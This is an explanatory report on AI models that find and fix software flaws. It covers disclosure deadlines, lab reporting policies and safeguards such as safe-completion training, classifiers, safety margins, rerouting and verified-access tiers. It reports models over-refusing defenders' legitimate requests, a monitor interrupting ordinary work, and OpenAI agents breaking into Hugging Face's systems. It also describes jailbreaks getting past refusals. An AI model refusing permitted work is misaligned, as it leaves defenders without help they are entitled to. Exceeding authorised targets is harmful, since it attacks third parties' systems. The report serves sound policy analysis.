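Some of the differences come from what the agent knew at the start. In BountyBench, the agent received a description of the flaw it had to fix, while in EVMbench's patch task it had to find the flaw in a large body of code before fixing it.

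Even if the order were consistent, it would not rank risk, because the scores measure what an agent does alone, not the uplift it gives a person. An expert might turn a failed exploit into a working one in an hour, so an agent that scores zero could still provide considerable uplift. Heldt and colleagues say that "help" in their title refers to what the agents did by themselves.

Repair scores also don't measure whether people install a patch, and a patch can help attackers until people install it. *CyberBinGym* (2026) describes a test in which agents tried to exploit programs without seeing their source code. On 20 tasks, they succeeded in 10% of cases when they had only the vulnerable version, and in 25% when they could compare it with the patched version. The researchers had special access to the models with safeguards switched off, so ordinary users might succeed less often.

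There is more consistent evidence that agents usually repair a flaw much more easily once they know where it is, and in EVMbench they also exploited it more easily. A model that finds a difficult flaw can therefore supply the information missing for both an attack and a repair. This gives a developer some reason to be careful about who receives that information, but no reason to treat an open-ended request to fix a flaw as safer than a request to find it.

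Any ranking based on scores would also need frequent revision. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored 33.3% on EVMbench's exploit task, while GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released about six months later, scored 71.0%.

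## What do disclosure norms ask of whoever finds a flaw, and do they fit a model?

A model that finds a difficult flaw gives its user information that both attackers and defenders can use. People who hunt for flaws have handled such information for decades. Their norms deal mostly with who should be told about a flaw, in what order and how soon, and much less with whether anyone should look for it.

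### From private report to publication

Coordinated disclosure begins when the finder privately reports a flaw to someone who can repair it. Specialists call this person or company the vendor, even if it is a volunteer who gives the software away. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such reports since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) also describes deployers, who install the patch, and coordinators, who step in when a finder can't reach the vendor or when a flaw affects many vendors. Finland's cyber security centre acted as a coordinator when it passed on the second report of Heartbleed.

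Two international standards cover the vendor's side. In standard 29147, ISO/IEC (2018) gives vendors guidelines on receiving reports and publishing remedies. Standard 30111, from ISO/IEC (2019), covers the work in between, when the vendor investigates the report and repairs the flaw. The European edition of 29147, from ISO/IEC (2020), lists stages that run from preparation to the period after release. Together with the CERT guide, the standards describe roughly this sequence:

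1. The finder sends a private report, usually with a way to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real and works out how serious it is.
3. The vendor writes and tests a patch or some temporary protection.
4. Until the release, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. This is the embargo.
5. The vendor publishes the patch with a notice to users. The finder may publish the technical details then or some weeks later.
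6. The vendor watches for problems with the patch and corrects them.

An embargo is hardest to keep when many vendors share the faulty code, because each of them needs to know about the flaw and any of them can leak it. Moussouris counts Dan Kaminsky's disclosure of a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, as the first multiparty disclosure.

A vendor can ignore a private report for as long as the finder stays quiet, so many finders set a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45 days. When the deadline passes, the finder publishes the flaw even if nobody has written a patch. Attackers then learn of a flaw that users can't yet repair, but users who learn of it can switch off the affected service or restrict access to it. Google (2010) defended a 60-day limit for critical flaws on this ground. It lengthened the limit to 90 days in 2015.

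Finders have rarely had to publish an unpatched flaw. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had counted 1,927 issues since February 2015. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. These figures show that 90 days was usually enough when one skilled team reported a few hundred flaws a year. They don't prove that the deadlines made vendors faster, because there was no comparison group without deadlines.

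### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a patch within 90 days, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the flaw's details, so that users had time to install the patch. The team dropped the extra period on 13 November 2026 and now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not there is a patch (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

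At first, the new rule gives some users more time to install a patch. If a vendor releases a patch on day 47, the new rule delays publication from day 77 to day 90. But if the patch takes 83 days, users get 7 days to install it instead of 30. Once the limit is 30 days, Project Zero would publish both flaws before their patches existed, unless the vendors had become much faster.

Silvanovich gives three reasons for the change. Language models make it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw during the embargo. They also let attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so staying quiet after the patch creates "a false sense of secrecy". Finally, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, so it has no time to argue with each vendor about whether a repair counts. The team will still track repairs, but repairs no longer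 affect when it publishes.

Vendors told the team that an immediate cut would expose users to unpatched flaws. They also feared that some companies would give up on deadlines they couldn't meet, and that vendors would put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones from elsewhere. Phasing in the change deals with the first fear and perhaps the second. It does little about the third, because a vendor with few engineers will still be tempted to fix whichever flaw has the nearest deadline.

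Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a steeper cut. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, down from 90 for all flaws. It argues that the old norms assumed repairs would happen at human speed and two people would rarely find the same flaw. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate.

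| Finder | When it publishes an unpatched flaw | How long it withholds details after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | Normally after 45 days | No fixed period |
| Project Zero until November 2026 | After 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero now | After 90 days, falling to 60 in 2027 and 30 in 2028 | No separate period |
| Anthropic, for reports sent before 2027 | After 90 days | 45 days |
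| Anthropic, for reports sent from January 2027 | After 30 days if serious, otherwise 45 | 30 days |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | No fixed period |

Anthropic still withholds full details for a month after a patch, which Silvanovich considers pointless. In November, Google found an agent that wrote exploits from newly released patches, which supports Silvanovich's view. But a published explanation can help attackers who lack such a tool. Anthropic can shorten the wait if the details are already public.

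The two teams also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it, so all flaws should have the same deadline. This is right about discovery, but when a vendor can't repair everything in time, Anthropic's longer limit for minor flaws gives it a reason to repair the dangerous ones first.

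A shorter deadline protects people only if repairs speed up. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that some of Anthropic's serious reports had already passed the old 90-day limit, which was three times as long as the new one. Anthropic did not publish them at that point, and in November it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. A vendor may take a deadline less seriously after seeing the finder let it pass.

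### When the finder is a government

A government that finds a flaw can also keep it for spying, police work or military operations. The United States decides such cases through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency submits a newly discovered flaw to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which circulates it to other agencies. Their representatives weigh how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what the government could gain by using it.

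If they decide to disclose a flaw, an agency should tell the vendor within seven working days where possible. If they decide to keep the flaw secret, they review that decision each year. The charter presumes that disclosure is usually in the national interest, but it excludes some flaws that the government obtained under agreements with foreign or private partners.

In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware showed the danger of keeping a flaw secret. It used an NSA exploit for Windows that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, so delays in installing it were also to blame. If models make rediscovery more common, a secret flaw will lose its value sooner and the case for disclosure will be stronger. A yearly review also looks slow compared with 30-day deadlines.

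### A model can't keep an embargo

Coordinated disclosure depends on the finder being able to wait. A researcher can write to the vendor, agree on a disclosure date and say nothing until then, but a model immediately answers whoever asked and has no control over what that person does with the answer.

The laboratories' disclosure policies don't close this gap, because they cover only the laboratories' own discoveries. If a customer uses a model to find a flaw in OpenSSL, neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governs whether the customer reports the flaw, sells it or uses it to break into someone's server. The laboratory could hardly report every such flaw itself, since it would have to search its customers' conversations and pass on what it found.

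Open-ended fixes create a problem even when the user is honest. Suppose a programmer copies an open-source library into a product and asks a model to repair the copy. The programmer may not notice that one of the changes closed a vulnerability, or may not think to tell anyone. Every other copy of the library then stays vulnerable.

Under traditional disclosure norms, anyone may examine open-source code, and their duties begin once they find a flaw. A model that refuses to look for flaws applies a restriction before that point, because its developer can't rely on an anonymous user to accept those duties. This is a real reason to be stricter with a model than with a human researcher, but it applies equally to open-ended requests to fix code and requests for a security review.

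The norms also depend on the vendor being able to keep up with reports. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, that maintainers already faced a flood of poor AI-written reports, and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview, the model Glasswing's partners used at first, took two weeks to patch on average. If most of that time is spent working on the patch, a lone maintainer who repairs one flaw at a time can finish about two before a 30-day deadline, and the deadline stays the same however many reports arrive.

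### How laboratories report what their own models find

OpenAI set no fixed disclosure deadline because it expected its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, that would take longer to repair properly (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). Anthropic expected the same growth in discoveries but concluded in 2026 that flaws would not stay secret for long. OpenAI's approach is easier on volunteer maintainers, while Anthropic's does more for users whose vendor is slow to fix flaws.

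OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review every report before it goes out, including those that an automated system produced. The report stays private, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It can publish without consent if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, if the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted diligently, or if it judges that publication is needed to protect the public. A vendor therefore gets more time, but can't know in advance when OpenAI might publish without its consent.

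Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic also tries to reduce the burden on maintainers. It labels reports that came from AI, includes any possible patch it has, and tries to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project. It may extend the deadline by 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. If attackers are already using the flaw, it aims to publish after seven days. The new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, and Zorz notes that Anthropic gave no deadline for these.

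Project Glasswing shows that a secrecy rule can also be too strict. When the project began in April 2026, Anthropic required the roughly 50 partners not to share their findings outside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), the partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. This rule differed from an embargo, which ends and always includes the people who can fix the flaw.

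Critics objected that smaller organisations might not learn of dangers that the large companies knew about. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Anthropic changed the terms in May. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, the people partners may now tell include other firms' security teams, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. Partners still have to follow responsible disclosure practices, so they can't publish a flaw before anyone has had time to patch it. They don't have to share their findings, and neither outlet describes a rule against a partner repairing only its own copy of shared code.

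OpenAI's Patch the Planet tries to reduce maintainers' work, rather than only pace it, by sending them patches it has already tested. Combining finding and fixing in this way suits disclosure norms well, because the least useful report for maintainers is one that leaves them all the work. They still have to check each patch, because an AI-written repair can stop the known exploit without fixing the underlying flaw.

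### Flaws found and flaws patched

Published counts show how far repair has fallen behind. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, gives the earliest count for Anthropic's scans of open-source software. The later count comes from the same dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November. OpenAI gives the totals for Patch the Planet.

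| Programme | Flaws | Repairs | Repairs as a share of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2015 to 2019 | 1,927 issues | 1,867 fixed by the deadline or within the extension | 97% |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, May 2026 | 1,596 reported | 97 patched | 6% |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, November 2026 | 5,087 reported | 629 patched | 12% |
| Patch the Planet, autumn 2026 | 1,885 issues identified | 458 patches accepted | 24% |

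The rows don't measure quite the same thing. Vendors had not yet had 90 days to act on many of Anthropic's reports. Patch the Planet's total includes issues that nobody had yet confirmed, and one patch can repair several flaws. Maintainers had accepted about 69% of OpenAI's 661 patches, and some of the rest may still have been under review. That rate is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that supplying patches caused the higher share in the table, because the two companies chose different projects and worked with them differently.

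Recent reports can't explain all of Anthropic's backlog. The 1,596 reports it sent before 22 May were all more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had been for these reports, more than 900 would still have had no known patch. Some of those were probably duplicates, and Anthropic admits that it misses patches released without an announcement. But the contrast with Project Zero's earlier record is too large for either to explain much of it.

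The dashboard also shows how much work comes before a patch. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after this review. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly without it, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Human review limits how quickly the company can report flaws, but skipping it leaves that work to maintainers.

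The 94% includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. In the May figures, reviewers confirmed about 91% of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated serious, but agreed with that rating in only 62% of cases. Anthropic wrote that Cloudflare, another user, considered the model's rate of false alarms better than that of human testers, while Computing reports that Cloudflare warned that many findings still needed human review, particularly in languages such as C. Both accounts can be true if human testers also raise many false alarms.

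Duplicate reports add to maintainers' workload. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its totals in November, partly because many reported findings turned out to duplicate others it had found. If one laboratory can't always recognise its own duplicates, maintainers who hear from several will probably have to sort out many more.

Repair goes much faster when the finder owns the code. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes this speed mostly to companies fixing their own code, with no volunteer to contact. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. These are the companies' own counts, and they don't show how good the patches were. But they suggest that much of the delay in open-source repair comes from checking flaws,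 contacting volunteers and waiting, and that a model that writes better patches wouldn't remove that delay.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier responded to the May figures by complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to take its word for the rest. Anthropic can't publish the details of unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full description. Once the deadline has passed and the description is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered the text. Outsiders can then check what Anthropic knew and when, but until then they can't judge how serious the thousands of hidden findings are, which was a large part of Schneier's complaint.

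### A federal clearinghouse

The US government set up Gold Eagle as a central place to sort software flaws because so many organisations were reporting them. It launched on 14 July 2026 and stems from Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury secretary the leading role (Inside Privacy, 2026). Gold Eagle is meant to collect findings from government and industry, identify the most urgent and coordinate repairs. It doesn't order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

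It could help most with duplicate reports. In August the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency introduced a reporting tool that identifies duplicates and helps with checking reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems fair, since better sorting saves maintainers time but doesn't give them more people to write and test patches.

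Whether companies will trust it with unpatched flaws is less clear. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), written two weeks after the launch, noted that the administration had not explained how it would protect the information or set priorities. The executive order also has the Treasury consult the director of the NSA, which both uses and reports flaws. A company might reasonably want the government to promise not to exploit its flaw before the patch is finished.

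### When export controls covered disclosure

Governments have limited the exchange of security knowledge before, and unintentionally restricted defenders too. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control systems for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", and the technology needed to develop it. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

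The definition included software that gets around a computer's protections and makes a program follow someone else's instructions, as many exploits do. A researcher who explained an exploit to a foreign vendor so that the vendor could fix the flaw might therefore have needed an export licence. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, so many security companies and researchers objected that the government went back to renegotiate the text, with Moussouris among its experts.

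In December 2017 the members kept the controls but exempted technology that people exchange across borders to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The change took four years. The export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, but they too restricted access to a technology without separating defensive uses from other uses.

The 2017 exemption can't simply be copied into a model's rules, because a licensing officer can ask who will receive the information and why, and can punish an exporter who lied. A model usually has only the user's word to go on. The exemption still suggests that a rule based on the recipient and purpose is likely to obstruct fewer defenders than one based on whether the information describes a flaw, an exploit or a fix.

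### Flaws in the models themselves

Disclosure norms fit flaws in AI systems less well than flaws in ordinary software. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that, of 264 companies that sell AI products, 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their policies. Policies accepted reports of model extraction, or copying a model through its answers, in 90% of cases, but reports of jailbreaks in only 27%. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI's safety bounty also excludes some general bypasses of its content rules. Companies have some reason to exclude jailbreaks, because a jailbreak may have no single faulty line to correct, and blocking one wording can leave others that work. But a researcher who finds a serious one may then have no agreed place to report it, no deadline and no standard for deciding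 when the developer has fixed it. Other developers may also need to know, since the same method can work on their models, and Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process for developers to tell one another. Amazon reported its Fable 5 findings privately, but Anthropic had to withdraw the model before it had trained the classifier that served as the patch.

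## How do developers try to give defenders more help than attackers?

An AI developer can't make an anonymous user keep an embargo, so it tries to control what that user gets from the model. OpenAI and Anthropic combine training, classifiers and verified access, because each method misses some of what the others catch.

### Training a model to give part of an answer

Refusal training, the older method, teaches a model to answer some requests in full and decline the rest, depending on what the user seems to want. This works when the user admits to planning an attack, but much less well when the purpose is unclear. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two questions about lighting fireworks from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but one sounded a little more suspicious. The model flatly refused that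 one and answered the other in full.

Researchers at OpenAI proposed judging the answer instead of the user's apparent intent, a method they call safe completions. OpenAI first used it in GPT-5. The main test is whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The model answers harmless requests in full and gives only general guidance where the details would be dangerous. If even general guidance would break the rules, it refuses and suggests a safer alternative. It also refuses anyone who states a wish to do harm, even if it would give other people the same information.

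Training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request along with OpenAI's written policy, reasons about the policy and answers. After another model has filtered out the unsafe answers, the researchers train on the rest with the policy text removed, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. In the second stage, the model tries out answers and receives a score for each:

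reward = h × s

The reward is h × s, where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for an exploit to test a patch, and the policy forbids giving one. To use invented scores, a working exploit might get 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the flaw, with a scanner for vulnerable versions, might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Because the scores are multiplied, a completely unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, but a model that refuses whenever it is in doubt also gets little.

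To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users on sensitive subjects. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers when the user's purpose was unclear, and was about as safe as the other version when it was clear. Human reviewers also compared the two versions on 2,000 requests. They preferred the safe-completion answer for helpfulness in 53% of comparisons and the other answer in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. The safe-completion version's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

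OpenAI was testing its own method, and the sample mixed cybersecurity with other kinds of wrongdoing. The only detailed case study was about biology. The results are therefore good evidence for the general approach but only indirect evidence about software flaws.

Safe completions suit requests whose harm depends on the level of detail. Explaining how a type of flaw arises helps programmers avoid it and gives attackers little they couldn't read elsewhere. A working exploit for a particular server, however, can do damage immediately. The model can give an answer with a level of detail between these two.

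Partial answers work less well when a user asks a model to find or fix a flaw. A patch without its most important line doesn't fix the flaw, and a user who learns which function contains the flaw already has much of what they asked for. Safe completions can make a request for an exploit much less dangerous, but they help less when the user asks for an open-ended fix.

Safe completions also give the model no information about who is asking or what the user has already obtained elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the danger that a user will spread individually permissible steps across several sessions or accounts and combine them into something harmful. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit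 them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI gave Astra a second, stricter boundary, which the company switches on for accounts it considers higher-risk. Astra then refuses most of the dual-use security requests it would normally accept. OpenAI also trained Astra in simulated working environments, because an agent can do harm through the commands it runs as well as through what it writes.

Even after training, models don't refuse every harmful request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI adds other safeguards.

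### How wide to make the safety margin

Reading every conversation closely would take a lot of computing, so OpenAI checks conversations in two stages. A fast classifier first flags those about cybersecurity or dangerous biology. A slower model then compares the flagged answers with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI also uses classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a pattern that often precedes harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a separate check is complete. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each one.

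OpenAI uses this system to block people outside its verified access programme from running large-scale searches for flaws with AI agents or creating exploits that chain several flaws together. What it blocks depends on the scale and difficulty of the work as well as on whether the user wants to find, exploit or fix a flaw. This fits the idea of uplift fairly well, because an automated search of thousands of programs usually helps an attacker much more than a single flaw in one file.

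Wherever the boundary lies, the developer must also choose how wide to make the safety margin. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

A wider margin can catch more harmful requests, but it can also block many more legitimate ones. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 security requests come from attackers. With a narrow margin, the classifier might catch 80 of those and wrongly block 1% of the 9,900 legitimate requests, or 99. With a wide margin, it might catch 95 but wrongly block 10% of the legitimate requests, or 990. The wider margin blocks 15 more harmful requests and 891 more legitimate ones, or about 59 legitimate requests for each additional harmful one.

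Nobody outside the companies knows the actual numbers, but the problem exists wherever defenders greatly outnumber attackers. Blocking 59 requests to stop the attacker may well be justified if the answer could help shut down a power grid, but not if any scanner could have found the same flaw.

Anthropic also uses the margin as a buffer against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the boundary, so what they unlock is probably harmless. Anthropic's draft scale rates jailbreaks by how far the result goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the method works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that reaches only into the margin would score low on the first criterion. The buffer makes sense technically, but the dispute over Fable 5 showed that officials may treat even a minor breach as serious.

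Mistakes are most likely where defensive work closely resembles an attack. In spring 2026 the writer of a security newsletter, AppSec Santa (2026), asked Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, how a worm that targeted the tool stole its victims' access credentials. Claude Code refused to discuss it and linked to Anthropic's verification programme. A defender has to understand the theft to stop it, but the question involves the same techniques that the worm's author would ask about. This is one person's experience, though Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates.

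OpenAI warned of similar problems with Astra. The company runs a separate monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself, and this can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI says the interrupted tasks can include some with no obvious connection to security and some long-running agent tasks.

OpenAI also reviews whole accounts. Repeated attempts to chain exploits, for instance, can lead to closer monitoring, the stricter boundary, an invitation to apply for verified access, or a ban. But a professional who tests software all day may look much more suspicious than a criminal who asks one careful question. OpenAI calls account review "a coarse tool" because some of the accounts it flags belong to defenders.

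### Sending a blocked request to a weaker model

A developer can block a request to one model and still let another model answer it. When a classifier stopped a request to Fable 5, Anthropic told the user and passed the request to Opus 4.8. The argument for this is that it gave attackers no uplift, because anyone with an account could already use Opus 4.8. Defenders whose harmless questions had fallen into the safety margin still got some help.

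Rerouting a request to a weaker model does little to keep information about easy flaws from an attacker. Opus 4.8 could find all the flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5, so a rerouted request might have revealed them too. Rerouting does keep information about the hardest flaws from attackers, but it leaves defenders with a model that can't do the job. The weaker model may also write a worse patch without the user noticing.

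Some users will also be refused twice, because Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. It was one of the models whose restrictions Anthropic's verification programme originally loosened. Rerouting also won't deny attackers any capability once other companies offer everyone a model as good as Fable 5.

### Models trained to refuse less

A developer can switch off its classifiers for a verified user, but the refusals it trained into the model remain. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how these refusals affected requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with all its safeguards on and 2.0% with the outer safeguards off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the same model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

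OpenAI has offered such models since April 2026. The first was GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.4 for the most thoroughly verified users, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, still completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests, and security researchers complained about the refusals.

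OpenAI also tried to make GPT-5.6-Cyber, which came out in August, better at finding zero-days and writing exploits. The company used it to find more than 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system, each of which could give an intruder greater control of the machine. It also found two flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined these, and OpenAI reported them to Google. But in a test of finding flaws and writing clear reports on them, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this is because the specialised model's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. The ordinary model might therefore be more useful to a maintainer who has to act on the report.

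In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and reads a browser's protected cookies, without mentioning any defensive purpose. GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol refused, but the new version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, complied. With a model this permissive, protection depends mostly on who can use it and how closely the company watches what they do.

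The newest version, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits the researcher sets. This should help an honest user whose agent might otherwise break into someone else's system, as OpenAI's own agents did to Hugging Face. It protects much less against a dishonest user, who can set the limits to include the victim's system.

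Anthropic mostly offers verified users the same models with different safeguards, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it doesn't have to train a separate security model. But it warns that the model may still refuse work that approved users have permission to do, and that classifiers may still block such work.

### OpenAI's verified access

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to tell apart people who make the same request, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, it added further tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*).

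Since August, OpenAI has offered two tiers of access under the name Daybreak. Blue is for defensive work, such as confirming flaws, analysing malware and testing patches, while Red is for advanced research and authorised attacks. The access each tier gives depends on the model, as OpenAI explained in late November.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
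| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Anyone can still ask for a secure code review or a patch under the standard safeguards. Blue matters most for the next step, proving that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Blue raised the share of proof-of-concept tasks that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%. A programmer who wants to attack a program before and after a repair would notice that difference.

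But access to this help has narrowed. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. By late November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had it as an exception. Blue alone doesn't loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2, so a verified independent researcher usually gets no more security help from the newest models than an anonymous user. The researcher can still use Blue with somewhat older models, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's caution is understandable given how capable the new models are, but Blue, the tier meant for most defenders, is now of little use with them.

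Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security work and how they intend to use the models. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and a customer can't get access through a contract. Individuals must be at least 18 and use extra account security, which since September has included a physical security key. The looser safeguards are off by default, so approved users have to turn them on. These users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and can't offer the access to their customers.

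### Anthropic's verified access

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to have one level, but it has had three since October 2026. The three levels apply to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models in those lines. Anthropic describes them as follows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking and confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most dangerous techniques |
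| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

No tier permits mass destruction of data, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Most power companies and hospitals would need only Defense Access, because running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier. Former members of Project Glasswing move into the top tier without a new review for current models.

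Anthropic's Defense Access tier covers confirming a flaw, but the company lists exploit development under Red Team Access. A volunteer maintainer who wants an exploit to test a patch could fall under either tier. As an individual, the maintainer can apply only for Defense Access, so whether they get help depends largely on how the classifiers treat a minimal proof of concept.

Anthropic asks for more evidence at the higher tiers. An individual needs a paid account and an official photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm that applies for Red Team Access can qualify with a recent CVE credited to it or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or test report. A company's own attack team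 must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance.

This evidence shows that an applicant does real security work, but it can't show that a particular request is part of that work. A certified tester can paste in a stranger's program as easily as an anonymous user can, so Anthropic still needs classifiers and monitoring after approving someone.

For this reason, Anthropic normally requires everyone in the programme to let it retain their data, though some organisations already have an exemption. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage that they control. OpenAI handles retention separately from approval, so joining Daybreak doesn't entitle a customer to have its data deleted. A customer that does have a deletion agreement must set up another form of safety processing to use GPT-6 Cyber.

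Without a record of conversations, a developer can't easily notice that an approved user has begun searching other people's software for flaws. But a security team's conversations may describe flaws that nobody has repaired, so a large store of these records would be valuable to a thief. Letting customers hold the records could reduce that danger, as long as the developer can still examine them when something looks wrong.

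### Who gets left out?

The defenders who would gain most from these models often find it hardest to qualify for the verification programmes. A small charity may have no security staff, certificates or published research, and volunteers may maintain important software under pseudonyms that no identity check would accept. Anthropic doesn't offer its programme on free accounts, and individuals can't reach the higher tiers of either company's programme.

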